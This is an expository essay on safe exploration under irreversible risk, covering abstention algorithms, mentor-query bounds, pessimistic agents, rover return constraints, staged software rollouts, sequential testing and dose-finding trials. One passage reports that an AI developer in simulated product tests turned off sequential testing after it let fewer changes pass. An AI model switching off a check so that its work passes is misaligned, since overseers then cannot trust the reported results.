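Suppose a system has two actions it has never tried. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, the other leads to a reward of 0, and neither can be undone. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Over 10,000 steps, the wrong choice loses 9,999 in reward, and a system that picks at random loses about 5,000 on average. A cautious probe doesn't help, because trying either action once fixes the reward for every later step.

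*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) describes a harsher version, in which one action is unboundedly good and the other unboundedly bad. The system can still only guess which is which. If it takes neither action, it avoids the unbounded loss but gives up the unbounded gain, so its regret is unbounded too. Any useful guarantee therefore needs information that doesn't come from trying the actions. In SafeOpt, for example, the operator supplies a safe starting point and a limit on how fast performance can change.

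### Learning when to abstain

Liaw and Plaut study a system that already has a policy for familiar cases. Each case is a list of $n$ numbers, $x$. The system either *commits* by following the policy or *abstains* for a reward of 0. Committing gives a mean reward $r(x)$ that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. When the system abstains, it gets no information about what committing would have done, just as a bank that refuses a loan doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

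The distance of a case $x$ from the origin, $\|x\|$, measures how unfamiliar the case is. At the origin, committing is known to have a positive mean reward. As in SafeOpt, the mean rewards of two cases $x$ and $x'$ differ by at most $L\|x - x'\|$.

One theorem shows that a system that always commits to its first case can have an infinite expected loss from that one decision. This happens when the reward is $r(x) = 1 - L\|x\|$ and cases come from a distribution with such a heavy tail that their average distance from the origin is infinite. UCB1 would commit to its first case because it begins by trying every arm once. Abstaining for a fixed number of rounds before the first commitment doesn't help. If the tail is light enough that the average distance is finite, the expected loss from the first commitment is finite too.

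The other theorem puts all $T$ cases at distance $T$ from the origin. The reward for committing is either 1 everywhere or $1 - L\|x\|$, which are equal at the origin. With $T$ = 1,000 and $L$ = 0.5, a system that commits once loses 499 if committing is harmful, and a system that never commits loses 1,000 if committing is safe. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the expected loss is at least about 250 whatever the system does. This loss grows in proportion to $T$, so no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss per decision shrinks.

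Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut propose an algorithm that always abstains outside a *trusted region*, a ball around the origin with radius $\ln T$. It divides the region into cubes, or bins, with sides of length $w = T^{-1/(n+2)}$, and keeps the average reward $\hat{\mu}_B$ from its $k_B$ commitments in each bin $B$. With one feature and 10,000 decisions, the radius is about 9.2 and each bin is about 0.046 wide. Inside the region the system commits unless

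$$\hat{\mu}_B + \gamma(k_B) + L\sqrt{n}\,w < 0,$$

where $\gamma(k_B)$ allows for chance errors in the average and the last term for differences between cases in the same bin.

Inside the trusted region, the system is as optimistic as UCB and commits until the evidence rules out a gain. Only the region's radius limits the risk it takes. Because the reward is positive at the origin and falls by at most $L$ per unit, a case 9.2 units away cannot have a mean reward below $-9.2L$. That loss is small over 10,000 decisions, but the bound does not protect an operator who could not survive a loss of that size. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a fixed $T$, since a long enough run can absorb any of them.

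If cases arrive independently from one fixed distribution, the expected regret per decision is at most of order

$$(L + \sigma^2)\,\frac{(\ln T)^{n+1}}{T^{1/(n+2)}} + \bar{\nu}(\ln T),$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards and $\bar{\nu}(R)$ is the probability that a case lies at least $R$ from the origin. The second term is the cost of abstaining from unfamiliar cases that might have been fine. As $T$ grows, the trusted region takes in nearly every case, and the average loss per decision falls to zero.

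Doing so may take a very long time. A system that always abstains never loses more than 1 per decision. With one feature, and with $L$, $\sigma$ and the bound's unstated constant all set to 1, the first term of the bound alone exceeds 1 until $T$ reaches about 500 million. More features make the bound worse, as Liaw and Plaut concede, because the power of $T$ in the denominator shrinks towards zero. The algorithm also must be given $L$ and $\sigma$, and the proof fails if conditions drift. Liaw and Plaut suggest that the system could learn faster by using results from neighbouring bins and by expanding the trusted region around bins it has found to be good.

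### Asking for help

A system with a human supervisor can also get information by asking for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) define the payoff of each decision as the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is then the product of the payoffs. A system with a payoff of 0.999 at every step has a near-perfect average payoff, but only a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe.

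The system can ask a *mentor*, who shows what they would do in the present case. If $\mu_t(x_t, a)$ is the payoff of action $a$ at step $t$ and $m(x_t)$ is the mentor's action, regret is the difference between two chances of survival:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, a_t).$$

The aim is for this total difference to shrink to zero as $T$ grows, which is much stricter than shrinking the average loss per decision. The system has no access to the payoffs, since in practice people observe only whether a disaster happened. It relies instead on *local generalization*, the assumption that if the mentor chose an action in a similar case $x'$, copying it in case $x$ lowers the payoff by at most $L\|x - x'\|$.

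Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case a system must either keep asking for advice at a steady rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. Their proof represents cases as numbers between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the system can't use advice about one section to learn which action is safe in the next.

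Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million decisions, and 1,000 questions to the mentor, with $L$ = 1. At least nine tenths of the sections never get a question, and the system guesses wrong in about half of those. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the system makes about 450,000 of them, so it has roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving them all. The mentor would have survived for certain.

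The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The paper measures simplicity by the Littlestone or VC dimension, both standard measures of how many different patterns a class of policies can produce. With the VC dimension, the cases also must not be too concentrated in any small region.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, queries the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weights of policies whose actions differ from the mentor's answers. At each step it draws a policy according to these weights. It takes that policy's action only if the mentor has already chosen the same action in a sufficiently similar case. Otherwise, it queries the mentor. The random queries keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. Both the regret and the share of decisions that require a query then fall to zero.

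The number of questions still grows quickly, at a rate of about $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ for $T$ decisions and $n$ features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a million decisions would require 100,000 questions with one feature and about 720,000 with ten. With ten features, the mentor would have to answer questions about 72 percent of the decisions, so the system would save the mentor little work.

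The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to systems whose actions change their later situation, sometimes permanently. It compares separate runs of the mentor and the system from the same starting point, so if the system enters Hell while the mentor enters Heaven, every step the system spends in Hell adds to its regret. The proof splits this regret into two parts. One compares the states the system reaches with those the mentor would have reached, and the other compares their actions in the system's own states. A guarantee of avoiding catastrophe in every environment limits both parts. With $T$ steps, the total regret is at most $T + 1$ times the regret in the catastrophe problem (there measured as a sum of payoffs, not a product). Since the regret in the catastrophe problem falls to zero, so does the average loss per step.

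The method depends on recognising unfamiliar cases. The 2025 paper gives the example of spots on an X-ray, where 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, a system that compares only sizes will copy the wrong advice. The paper assumes that the system measures similarity perfectly, but acknowledges that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a major open problem and that its algorithm is not ready for practical use.

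### Why an agent that tries everything destroys itself

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argue that a system without a mentor, however clever, cannot both learn enough to act optimally in any world and survive. Their argument assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current position. This seems like a modest requirement, since even an agent stuck in a trap can meet it by earning as much reward as the trap allows.

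They then assume that the real environment contains no heaven, meaning no course of action that brings nearly maximal reward forever.

They show from these two premises that the agent must try everything, over and over. Suppose it has pressed a certain button twenty times and never presses it again, though it keeps having the chance. In some possible world, everything so far has gone exactly as in the real one, but the twenty-first press brings maximal reward forever. The agent cannot rule this world out from its records. If it never pressed the button again, it would forever fall short of the best possible reward in that world, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. The bound of Lai and Robbins depends on a similar world that the agent could confuse with the real one.

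The last premise is that some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed sequence of actions destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$. The agent must try that sequence infinitely often, and its chance of surviving $m$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, it has less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 500 attempts. Given unlimited time, the agent is therefore certain to be either destroyed or incapacitated, which is Cohen and colleagues' term for losing the ability to destroy itself.

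The conclusion is weaker than it sounds in two respects. It sets no date, so the destruction might not come within the machine's working life. "Incapacitated" could also describe an agent whose owner has confined it for its own protection. Cohen and colleagues reply that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself. That seems right, since blocking off one danger, such as a staircase, leaves many others.

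The easiest premise to give up is optimality in every computable world. An agent that considers the paradise button very unlikely can then stop pressing it. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. There is a 50 percent chance that the date never comes, and the agent values rewards at each step at 0.9 times those at the step before. At the start, trying the second action has an expected value of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. After a failure at step 100, the probability that the date never comes is 102/103, and another try is worth at most 0.46. A Bayesian agent that reaches this point stops exploring for good, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable even though it might miss large rewards.

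One proposed agent, called Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from watching, the more likely it is to hand over control. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of handing over control falls to zero.

### Acting on the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, turn the paradise button upside down. Their agent gives a probability to each of many models of the world. It takes the most probable models until they cover a share $\beta$ of its belief, such as 95 percent, and chooses the policy whose expected reward is highest in the worst of them:

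$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_{\beta}} V_{\nu}^{\pi}.$$

Here $V_{\nu}^{\pi}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in world $\nu$, and $\mathcal{M}_{\beta}$ is the set of models the agent has kept. It hands control to a mentor if every policy might earn nothing, or if the mentor seems likely to do much better.

Consider some event $E$ that has never happened, such as a fire in the reactor hall. One possible world matches the real one until $E$ happens and then pays nothing forever. As long as $E$ has not happened, the two worlds predict the same observations, so no evidence can make the agent favour the real one over the other. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the bad world stays in the set, and any policy that immediately causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause $E$ is at most

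$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E},$$

where $w_E$ is the probability it gave the bad world at the start. The designers never have to describe $E$, which is a great advantage when they have not thought of it.

The bound can require extreme pessimism. If $w_E$ is 1 in 1,000, keeping the risk below 1 percent requires a $\beta$ of 0.99999. The theorem also applies equally to a first fire and a first cure, so a very pessimistic agent leaves both to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter mention experiments by Gaskett in 2003 in which a related worst-case method did more harm than good. Their agent is purely theoretical, because the calculation is intractable except for very simple classes of models.

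### Keeping a way back

A skier who doesn't know the mountain can still avoid valleys without a lift. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, apply this rule to robots. They let a robot explore only if, whenever someone recalls it, it could return home with a probability of at least $\delta$. (Here $\delta$ is a chance of success, not of failure.) If $\pi_o$ is the outward policy, $\pi_r$ the return policy and $T$ the time of the recall, the requirement is

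$$\text{some } \pi_r \text{ satisfies } \Pr(\text{home by } \pi_r \text{ after following } \pi_o \text{ until } T) \ge \delta.$$

The rule has to apply to whole policies, because a list of forbidden places would not account for repeated risks. If a path has a 1 percent chance of giving way at each crossing, a robot can reasonably cross it once, but it has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 crossings.

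The robot also needs a single return policy that works despite its uncertainty about the map. Suppose the way home is equally likely to run north or south of a ridge, and a wrong turn is fatal. A way home exists, but the robot has only a 50 percent chance of finding it. Averaging the possible maps hides a similar danger. If a slope is equally likely to be always climbable or never climbable, the average map gives each attempt a 50 percent chance. At least one of ten attempts then appears almost certain to succeed, though the real chance is still 50 percent.

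Deciding whether any sufficiently safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore imposed a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, though it rules out some safe routes. They simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. They used the fall in the entropy of its terrain map to measure how much it learned.

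| Required chance of return | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no requirement to keep a way back learned least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the rovers that did keep a way back, greater safety meant less learning. No rover could meet a requirement that its return be certain.

A robot that is able to return can still break something on the way. In another simulation of Martian terrain, *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combined a safety limit with a requirement that the rover be able to return. With only the safety limit, the rover quickly reached a place that had no safe path to its next target. With only the return requirement, the planner treated every place as reachable and explored unsafely.

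### The value of waiting

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that uncertainty gives a reason to delay an irreversible development of land, even for someone who is not averse to risk. The extra value of keeping the choice open until more information arrives became known as *quasi-option value*.

Suppose a government can dam a valley now or decide next year. Building now brings an extra 10 in the first year. After that, the dam is worth 40 more than the valley if the valley turns out to be ordinary, and 30 less if it holds something precious. The two cases are equally likely.

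| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build now | 10 + 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 30 = 15 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 30 = 5 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 0.5 × 40 = 20 |

A government that ignored the chance to learn would compare 15 with 5 and build. But the quasi-option value is 20 − 5 = 15, which exceeds the 10 it would gain by building early, so it should wait. The quasi-option value is the value of information from the earlier lending example, except that the government can use the information only if it has not yet built.

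Waiting for next year's survey is better than building now only if the survey is accurate enough. Suppose it is right only 80 percent of the time. If the government builds after a favourable survey, it gains 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 30 = 26 on average. The survey is favourable half the time, so waiting is worth 13, which is less than the value of building now.

The information also has to be available without taking the irreversible step. If building the dam were the only way to learn what the valley was worth, waiting would provide no information and the quasi-option value would be zero. Liaw and Plaut's system is in this position whenever it abstains. Delay then helps only if someone can find a reversible trial, a mentor or another source of evidence.

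### When caution does the damage

Abstaining can do harm. A car that stops in the fast lane because the road looks unfamiliar may cause a crash, and a surgical robot cannot just stop halfway through an operation. Liaw and Plaut's guarantee doesn't cover such cases, because it assumes that abstaining always earns a reward of 0.

Suppose 30 percent of patients with an infection die without treatment, and the death rate with a new drug is between 5 and 50 percent. A rule based on the worst case withholds the drug from everyone. If the true death rate with the drug is 5 percent, 25 of every 100 patients die who would have survived with it. A patient cannot recover from a fatal mistake, but the hospital can learn from it before treating the next patient. Whether a mistake is irreversible therefore depends partly on whose loss the decision maker counts.

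Help from a human operator can arrive too late to prevent a mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel give a signal delay of 16.6 minutes for a Mars rover, which could drive about 20 metres before new instructions arrived. If a remote operator takes five seconds to respond, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres in that time. The car needs a fallback that is safe for those five seconds, such as slowing down in its lane, and the designer has to test that fallback too.

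Mentors also make mistakes. If each of a mentor's decisions carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, the mentor has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of making a million decisions without one. A system that copied the mentor perfectly would have zero regret but would almost certainly cause a catastrophe over those million decisions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell acknowledge that their guarantee becomes trivial with a mentor like this, and suggest avoiding applications for which no reliably safe mentor exists.

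It also matters whether the software asks the mentor to approve its plan or asks what the mentor would do. If the mentor can recognise dangerous actions, letting the mentor veto them interferes least with an otherwise capable system, as Cohen and colleagues observe. But Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are too complicated to stumble into. A pilot who would never think of a certain dangerous manoeuvre might still approve it when the software proposes it. In that case, it is safer for the software to ask what the pilot would do.

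## Running a live experiment: exposure, monitoring and stopping

A reversible mistake still does harm until someone stops it. The harm depends on how many people the experiment reaches and how long its operators take to notice the problem and switch the experiment off, so they should plan for both before it starts.

### One experiment from plan to clean-up

Netflix deliberately breaks parts of its streaming service to find out whether the rest keeps working, a practice called *chaos engineering*. According to *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018), chaos engineering differs from ordinary fault injection mainly because it runs on the live system. Engineers see a fault's effects at full scale and under real demand, but they risk corrupting data, annoying customers and losing money.

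Chaos Monkey, a long-running Netflix tool, shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines. *Chaos Engineering* (2017) credits it with getting the company's engineers to routinely design services that survive such failures. In *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019), Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues describe a later platform that injects narrower faults, and follow one experiment from start to finish.

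The experiment tests the hypothesis that if the service that remembers where people stopped watching fails, they can still watch videos and will only lose their place. The platform picks 1 percent of users at random to get the fault and another 1 percent as a control group, and gives each group its own small copy of the servers. Together, all the experiments running at one time may affect at most 5 percent of the traffic in any region.

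The platform measures harm mainly by the number of videos that start successfully. Netflix's usual monitoring data are about five minutes old, so the platform runs a separate counter that reports every second. It stops the experiment early if the fault hurts users too much. It rolls back by withdrawing the instruction that redirects users and injects the fault, then shutting down the temporary servers. A more careful statistical comparison of the two groups follows. If an automatically generated experiment fails, the platform won't repeat it until an engineer has looked at the result.

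The record should let someone who was not there reconstruct the decision. *AgentX* (2026), which describes software agents that test changes to recommender systems, gives a useful template. Each verdict (keep, extend or discard the change) comes with the measured effect, the state of the harm measures, the statistical method, the observation period and any caveats. Severe deterioration blocks a change outright, and a moderate warning goes to a person.

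Engineers use *blast radius* to mean the part of a system that a test can affect. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of such testing, finds wide support for starting with small experiments on part of a system, though several authors have reservations about testing on live systems at all. Limits set in advance matter because monitoring can't prevent the first harm. In the experiments that *FIRE* (2026) evaluates, the monitors stopped a run only after a violation had become visible, while other mechanisms redirected its effects and limited which machines they could reach.

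A small blast radius also limits what the engineers learn. Netflix runs these experiments only on weekdays from 9 to 5, when staff can respond quickly, so the engineers learn little about how a backup performs on a Saturday night. If video fails completely on one rare brand of television, the total number of successful starts barely changes. Basiri and colleagues could include more of those televisions, but they have been reluctant to expose a larger share of the owners. Error counts are more sensitive to failures in small groups, but a single faulty device can produce many errors, so the team had to raise the threshold for an automatic stop substantially.

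### Letting exposure grow in stages

In a *staged release*, a company gives a new version to a small share of users and increases the share only after each stage passes its checks. Shadow running can come first, since it exposes nobody. The harm that a fault can do before the company stops it is

$$\text{cases exposed per hour} \times \text{excess harm rate} \times \text{hours until stopped}.$$

Suppose an online shop handles 20,000 payments an hour and its new payment software makes an extra 5 percent of them fail. The monitor needs about 100 payments to detect the problem, and switching back takes another 15 minutes.

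| Share on new software | Payments exposed per hour | Hours until stopped | Extra failed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 0.30 | 30 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 0.26 | 130 |

Five of the failures occur at every stage, because the monitor needs 100 payments however fast they arrive. The rest occur during the 15 minutes it takes to switch back, and only these increase with exposure. A shop that could switch back instantly would gain much less from starting with low exposure.

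Mild faults can do more harm before detection than severe ones. If the software makes only an extra 0.5 percent of payments fail, the monitor needs about 5,000 payments to detect the fault, and 25 of them fail because of it. At the 1 percent stage this takes 25 hours, so an eight-hour stage will probably end before the monitor detects the fault.

Companies often follow a fixed timetable, such as the seven-day schedule that Apple offers for app updates. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, instead calculate each stage from a stated risk. The company chooses a loss budget and a failure probability $\delta$, then divides $\delta$ among $T$ stages so that their tolerances $\Delta_t$ satisfy

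$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\Delta_t) \le \delta.$$

After each stage, the algorithm updates its estimates of the new version's effect and the remaining budget. It then exposes the largest group for which the predicted chance of exceeding the budget stays within $\Delta_t$, up to half of all users.

Suppose the company accepts a 5 percent chance of losing more than 1,000 over five stages, or about 1 percent per stage. Its prior for the average effect per user has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and revenue from individual users has a standard deviation of 1. The first stage can then include about 4,200 users. If they bring in the same revenue as an equally large control group, the second stage can include about 16,000 more.

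These numbers depend heavily on the prior. A fault that causes a loss of 1 per user would cause a total loss of 4,200 in the first stage, but such a fault is practically impossible under a prior with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a standard deviation of 1, the first stage shrinks to about 430 users. Li and colleagues recommend a wide prior when the company knows little about the change. They also assume that one user's outcome doesn't depend on who else has the new version, which would be false if the new software overloaded a shared database.

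### Why repeated looks spoil an ordinary test

An operator who wants to stop harm quickly has to check the data often, but an ordinary significance test is valid for only one check. When there is no real difference, a single test at the usual 5 percent level gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that checking five times and stopping at the first significant result raises this to about 14 percent, and checking ten times raises it to about 19 percent.

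Each look at the data is another opportunity for the result to cross the significance threshold by chance. Testing ten separate datasets would produce at least one false alarm 40 percent of the time. The figure for ten looks is lower because each look includes the data from earlier ones. As the number of looks grows, a false alarm becomes nearly certain, as Robbins warned.

An experimenter who fixes the number of looks at the data in advance can control the overall false positive rate by using a stricter threshold at each look. McPherson found that testing at 1.07 percent on each of ten looks keeps the overall rate at 5 percent, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. He wanted the number and timing of the looks written into the trial protocol. Statisticians call this a *group sequential design*, and *Let Them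 Peek* (2026) adapts it to online experiments.

An experiment that checks its results daily can divide its 5 percent false-alarm limit unequally among the checks. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes simulated product tests in which an AI developer wrote a rule requiring a p-value below 0.0004 on each of days 4 to 13 and below 0.0414 on day 14. For a single measure, the chance of a false alarm is at most 10 × 0.0004 + 0.0414 = 0.0454. The same developer had turned on sequential testing, then switched it off after a report showed that far fewer changes were passing. Versions of its analysis that kept the daily checks without any correction were among those that exceeded the 5 percent limit.

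### Tests that stay valid at every look

A release engineer may want to check after every payment, without deciding in advance when to stop. Some tests allow this, and the idea behind them is a fair bet. Imagine a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the new payment software is sound. After each payment, the stake is multiplied by the probability of that result if the software is faulty, divided by its probability if the software is sound:

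$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \frac{p_{\text{faulty}}(y_i)}{p_{\text{sound}}(y_i)}.$$

If 2 percent of payments normally fail and the fault raises this to 7 percent, each failed payment multiplies the stake by 3.5 and each successful one by about 0.95. With sound software, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 3.5 + 0.98 × 0.949 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to win, whatever rule they use for when to quit. If they quit as soon as the stake reaches 20, the chance of getting there can't exceed 1 in 20, since otherwise their average winnings would be more than the stake they started with. In general,

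$$\Pr\left(M_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} \text{ at any time } t\right) \le \alpha,$$

which is *Ville's inequality*. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) presents it as Markov's inequality extended to hold at all times at once. The engineer can look after every payment and stop when $M_t$ reaches 20, with at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm however long the test runs.

If the failure rate is 7 percent, the stake reaches 20 after about 90 payments on average. But if the rate is only 2.5 percent, this bet tends to lose money and will probably never raise an alarm. The usual remedy is to spread the stake over bets on many possible failure rates. A mixture of fair bets is still fair, so the guarantee holds, though the test reacts more slowly than a single bet on the right rate would.

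*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes a related method that Netflix uses to check new versions of its apps. One random group of users gets the new version and another gets a fresh copy of the old one. The test estimates the whole distribution of a measure in each group, such as the delay before a video starts, and draws a confidence band around each estimate. These bands form a *confidence sequence*, which means that, with the chosen probability, they all contain the true distributions throughout the test.

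A new version might leave the mean delay unchanged but make a few users with slow connections wait much longer. Comparing averages could miss this serious fault, so the test raises an alarm as soon as the two bands separate anywhere. It also ends when the data show that any difference is smaller than a tolerance the developer has set, because otherwise a test of sound software would usually run forever.

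In one Netflix release, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the new test detected it in about 11 seconds. In another release, the test took about 65 seconds to detect that videos were starting more slowly. Netflix's earlier tests would have needed at least 30 minutes in each case. At a steady rate of use, stopping after 11 seconds instead of 30 minutes exposes about 1/160 as many video starts to the bug. The method's developers chose these two cases, which don't show how often it misses a fault.

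Lindon and colleagues also ran 100 simulations with no difference between the groups and tested after every pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two ordinary tests gave 64 and 57 false alarms, while the sequential test gave none.

Sequential monitoring takes longer to detect small differences. With 1,000 observations and 95 percent confidence, an ordinary band around one group's distribution extends about 4.3 percentage points either side of the estimate, while the sequential band that Netflix uses extends about 8.7. The sequential band needs about four times as many observations to become as narrow. A team that can wait for one planned analysis should probably use the ordinary test, but operators usually can't wait while their users are suffering.

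### Finding a tolerable dose

Phase I cancer trials are perhaps the most developed probes with a stated risk. Researchers give a new drug to people for the first time, usually patients with advanced cancer who have run out of standard treatments. Because too high a dose can injure a patient and too low a dose probably won't help, they look for the *maximum tolerated dose*, at which a chosen share of patients, often between a fifth and a third, would have unacceptable side effects.

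Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998), in *Cancer phase I clinical trials*, introduced *escalation with overdose control*. After each result, the researchers update a probability distribution for the maximum tolerated dose, $\gamma$. They then choose the next dose $x_{n+1}$ so that

$$\Pr(\gamma < x_{n+1} \mid \text{results so far}) = \alpha.$$

This is a chance constraint on each patient's dose. With $\alpha$ = 0.25, an overdose counts as three times as bad as an underdose of the same size.

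Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, describe one of the original applications, a trial of the drug 5-fluorouracil in combination with two others. Doses ranged from 140 to 425 mg per square metre of body surface, and the target was side effects in a third of patients. Suppose the researchers begin by treating every value of $\gamma$ in that range as equally likely. The first patient gets 140. If there are no serious side effects, the researchers learn something about the risk at 140 but nothing yet about where $\gamma$ lies above it. The second patient therefore gets the dose a quarter of the way up the range:

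$$140 + 0.25 \times (425 - 140) \approx 211.$$

If the first patient has serious side effects at 140, the trial stops or the researchers reconsider the dose range. The standard model assumes that the risk of side effects rises with dose along an S-shaped curve. Under that model, the third dose would be about 240 if the second patient tolerated 211, and about 165 if not.

Trials often start with a low $\alpha$ and raise it towards 0.5 as evidence accumulates. Wheeler and colleagues point out that raising $\alpha$ on a fixed schedule can increase the dose just after a patient has had serious side effects. They propose raising $\alpha$ only after a patient tolerates the treatment, and prove that the dose then never goes up after serious side effects.

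The accuracy of the stated probability depends on the model. *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2010) reports a trial that did not adjust doses for cancer type. Four of the 11 patients with kidney cancer (36 percent) had serious side effects, against a target of 20 percent, while the other patients got doses that were too low. The kidney cancer result is weak evidence on its own, since four or more of 11 patients would have serious side effects about 16 percent of the time at the target rate. The researchers still concluded that later trials should set doses by cancer type.

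Many trials still use the older *3+3 design*, which treats patients in groups of three and raises the dose if few enough have serious side effects. It needs no model and doctors know it well. But Burnett, Mozgunov and colleagues (2020), in *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*, object that it bases each decision only on patients at the current dose, and that the dose it selects can have a risk far from the intended one. In 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration rejected a proposal to use an alternative, escalation with overdose control, and required a variation of the 3+3 design. Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues (2015), in *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration*, responded with simulations in which the required design did worse, though two of the paper's four authors had helped develop the rejected method.

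### What early stopping gets wrong

Stopping early tends to exaggerate the effect that triggered the stop. Suppose a new version adds 2 percentage points to the failure rate, the first look has a standard error of 2 points, and the operator stops if the estimate is above 4 points. About 16 percent of such trials stop at the first look, and in all of them the estimate is more than twice the true effect.

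An overestimate of the harm often doesn't matter for a decision to roll back, because the operator needs to know that the new version is worse, not exactly how much worse. When the size matters, a confidence sequence still covers the true value with the stated probability when the test stops, even though the estimate in the middle of the band may be too high. Lindon and colleagues note that a developer can also keep the test running to narrow the band. That is reasonable if the new version slightly delays the start of a video, but hardly if it makes payments fail.

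A more serious objection is that a short test can only find harms that appear quickly. A test that lasts 65 seconds can't show whether annoyed customers will cancel next month. An operator can partly address this by stopping for harm at any moment but approving a release only after a minimum period. Drug trials have the same problem, because doctors usually decide on the next dose after one treatment cycle of three to six weeks, and some side effects appear later. Tighiouart and Rogatko describe designs that record when side effects occur and give partial weight to patients whose observation period has not ended, so that the trial can use their results before then.

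Small harms can also pass every test and then add up. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) addresses changes that a company launches because their measured effect was close to zero. It proposes that a central board set a limit on the expected loss from each such launch. The limit is more likely to block a change tested on too few users, because a noisy test can hide a larger loss. For example, if the estimated effect is zero with a standard error of 0.5 percent, the expected loss is about 0.2 percent, counting possible gains as zero.

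Even a strict limit on the harm from each launch allows a slow decline. Fifty releases that each make an app 0.2 percent slower make it about 10 percent slower together, though a test of any one release would probably miss the slowdown. To detect the decline, the company could keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old version through all fifty releases and compare them with everyone else.

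## Experiments on people: consent, fairness and authority

When a company keeps some users on an old version of its app for comparison, they miss both the improvements and the faults of the new one, and most of them will never find out why. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) asked what changes when software runs such experiments by itself. They also asked how these systems are designed, how they affect users, and why some common safeguards may not work on them. They considered these questions urgent because companies were already trying the techniques on a massive scale and large populations depend on services such as transport and healthcare.

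### Trials that no person selects

In a conventional drug trial, researchers choose the treatments, a review board reads the plan, and each patient signs a consent form. When a navigation app runs a bandit algorithm, engineers choose the algorithm and the list of roads, but the algorithm sends a particular driver down a side road at ten past eight on Tuesday because it has little recent data on that road. Nobody has considered whether this driver can spare the time. She sees an ordinary recommendation, so she can't refuse the trial or complain about it.

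A review board would also struggle with the plan. Under Thompson sampling, the app might send 30 percent of drivers down the side road in the morning and 2 percent by the evening. Approving only a fixed split would prevent the system from adapting, but approving whatever the algorithm does would place very little limit on it. The board could instead approve the algorithm together with limits, such as which roads it may try, the longest delay it may cause, the largest share of trips it may divert, and the results that would end the trial. The app then couldn't try an unlisted road, even if that road were the best one.

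Bird and colleagues organise the ethical questions around three principles from research on human subjects. Respect for persons means protecting users' autonomy, beneficence means minimising the risk to them, and justice means distributing that risk fairly.

### What counts as minimal risk?

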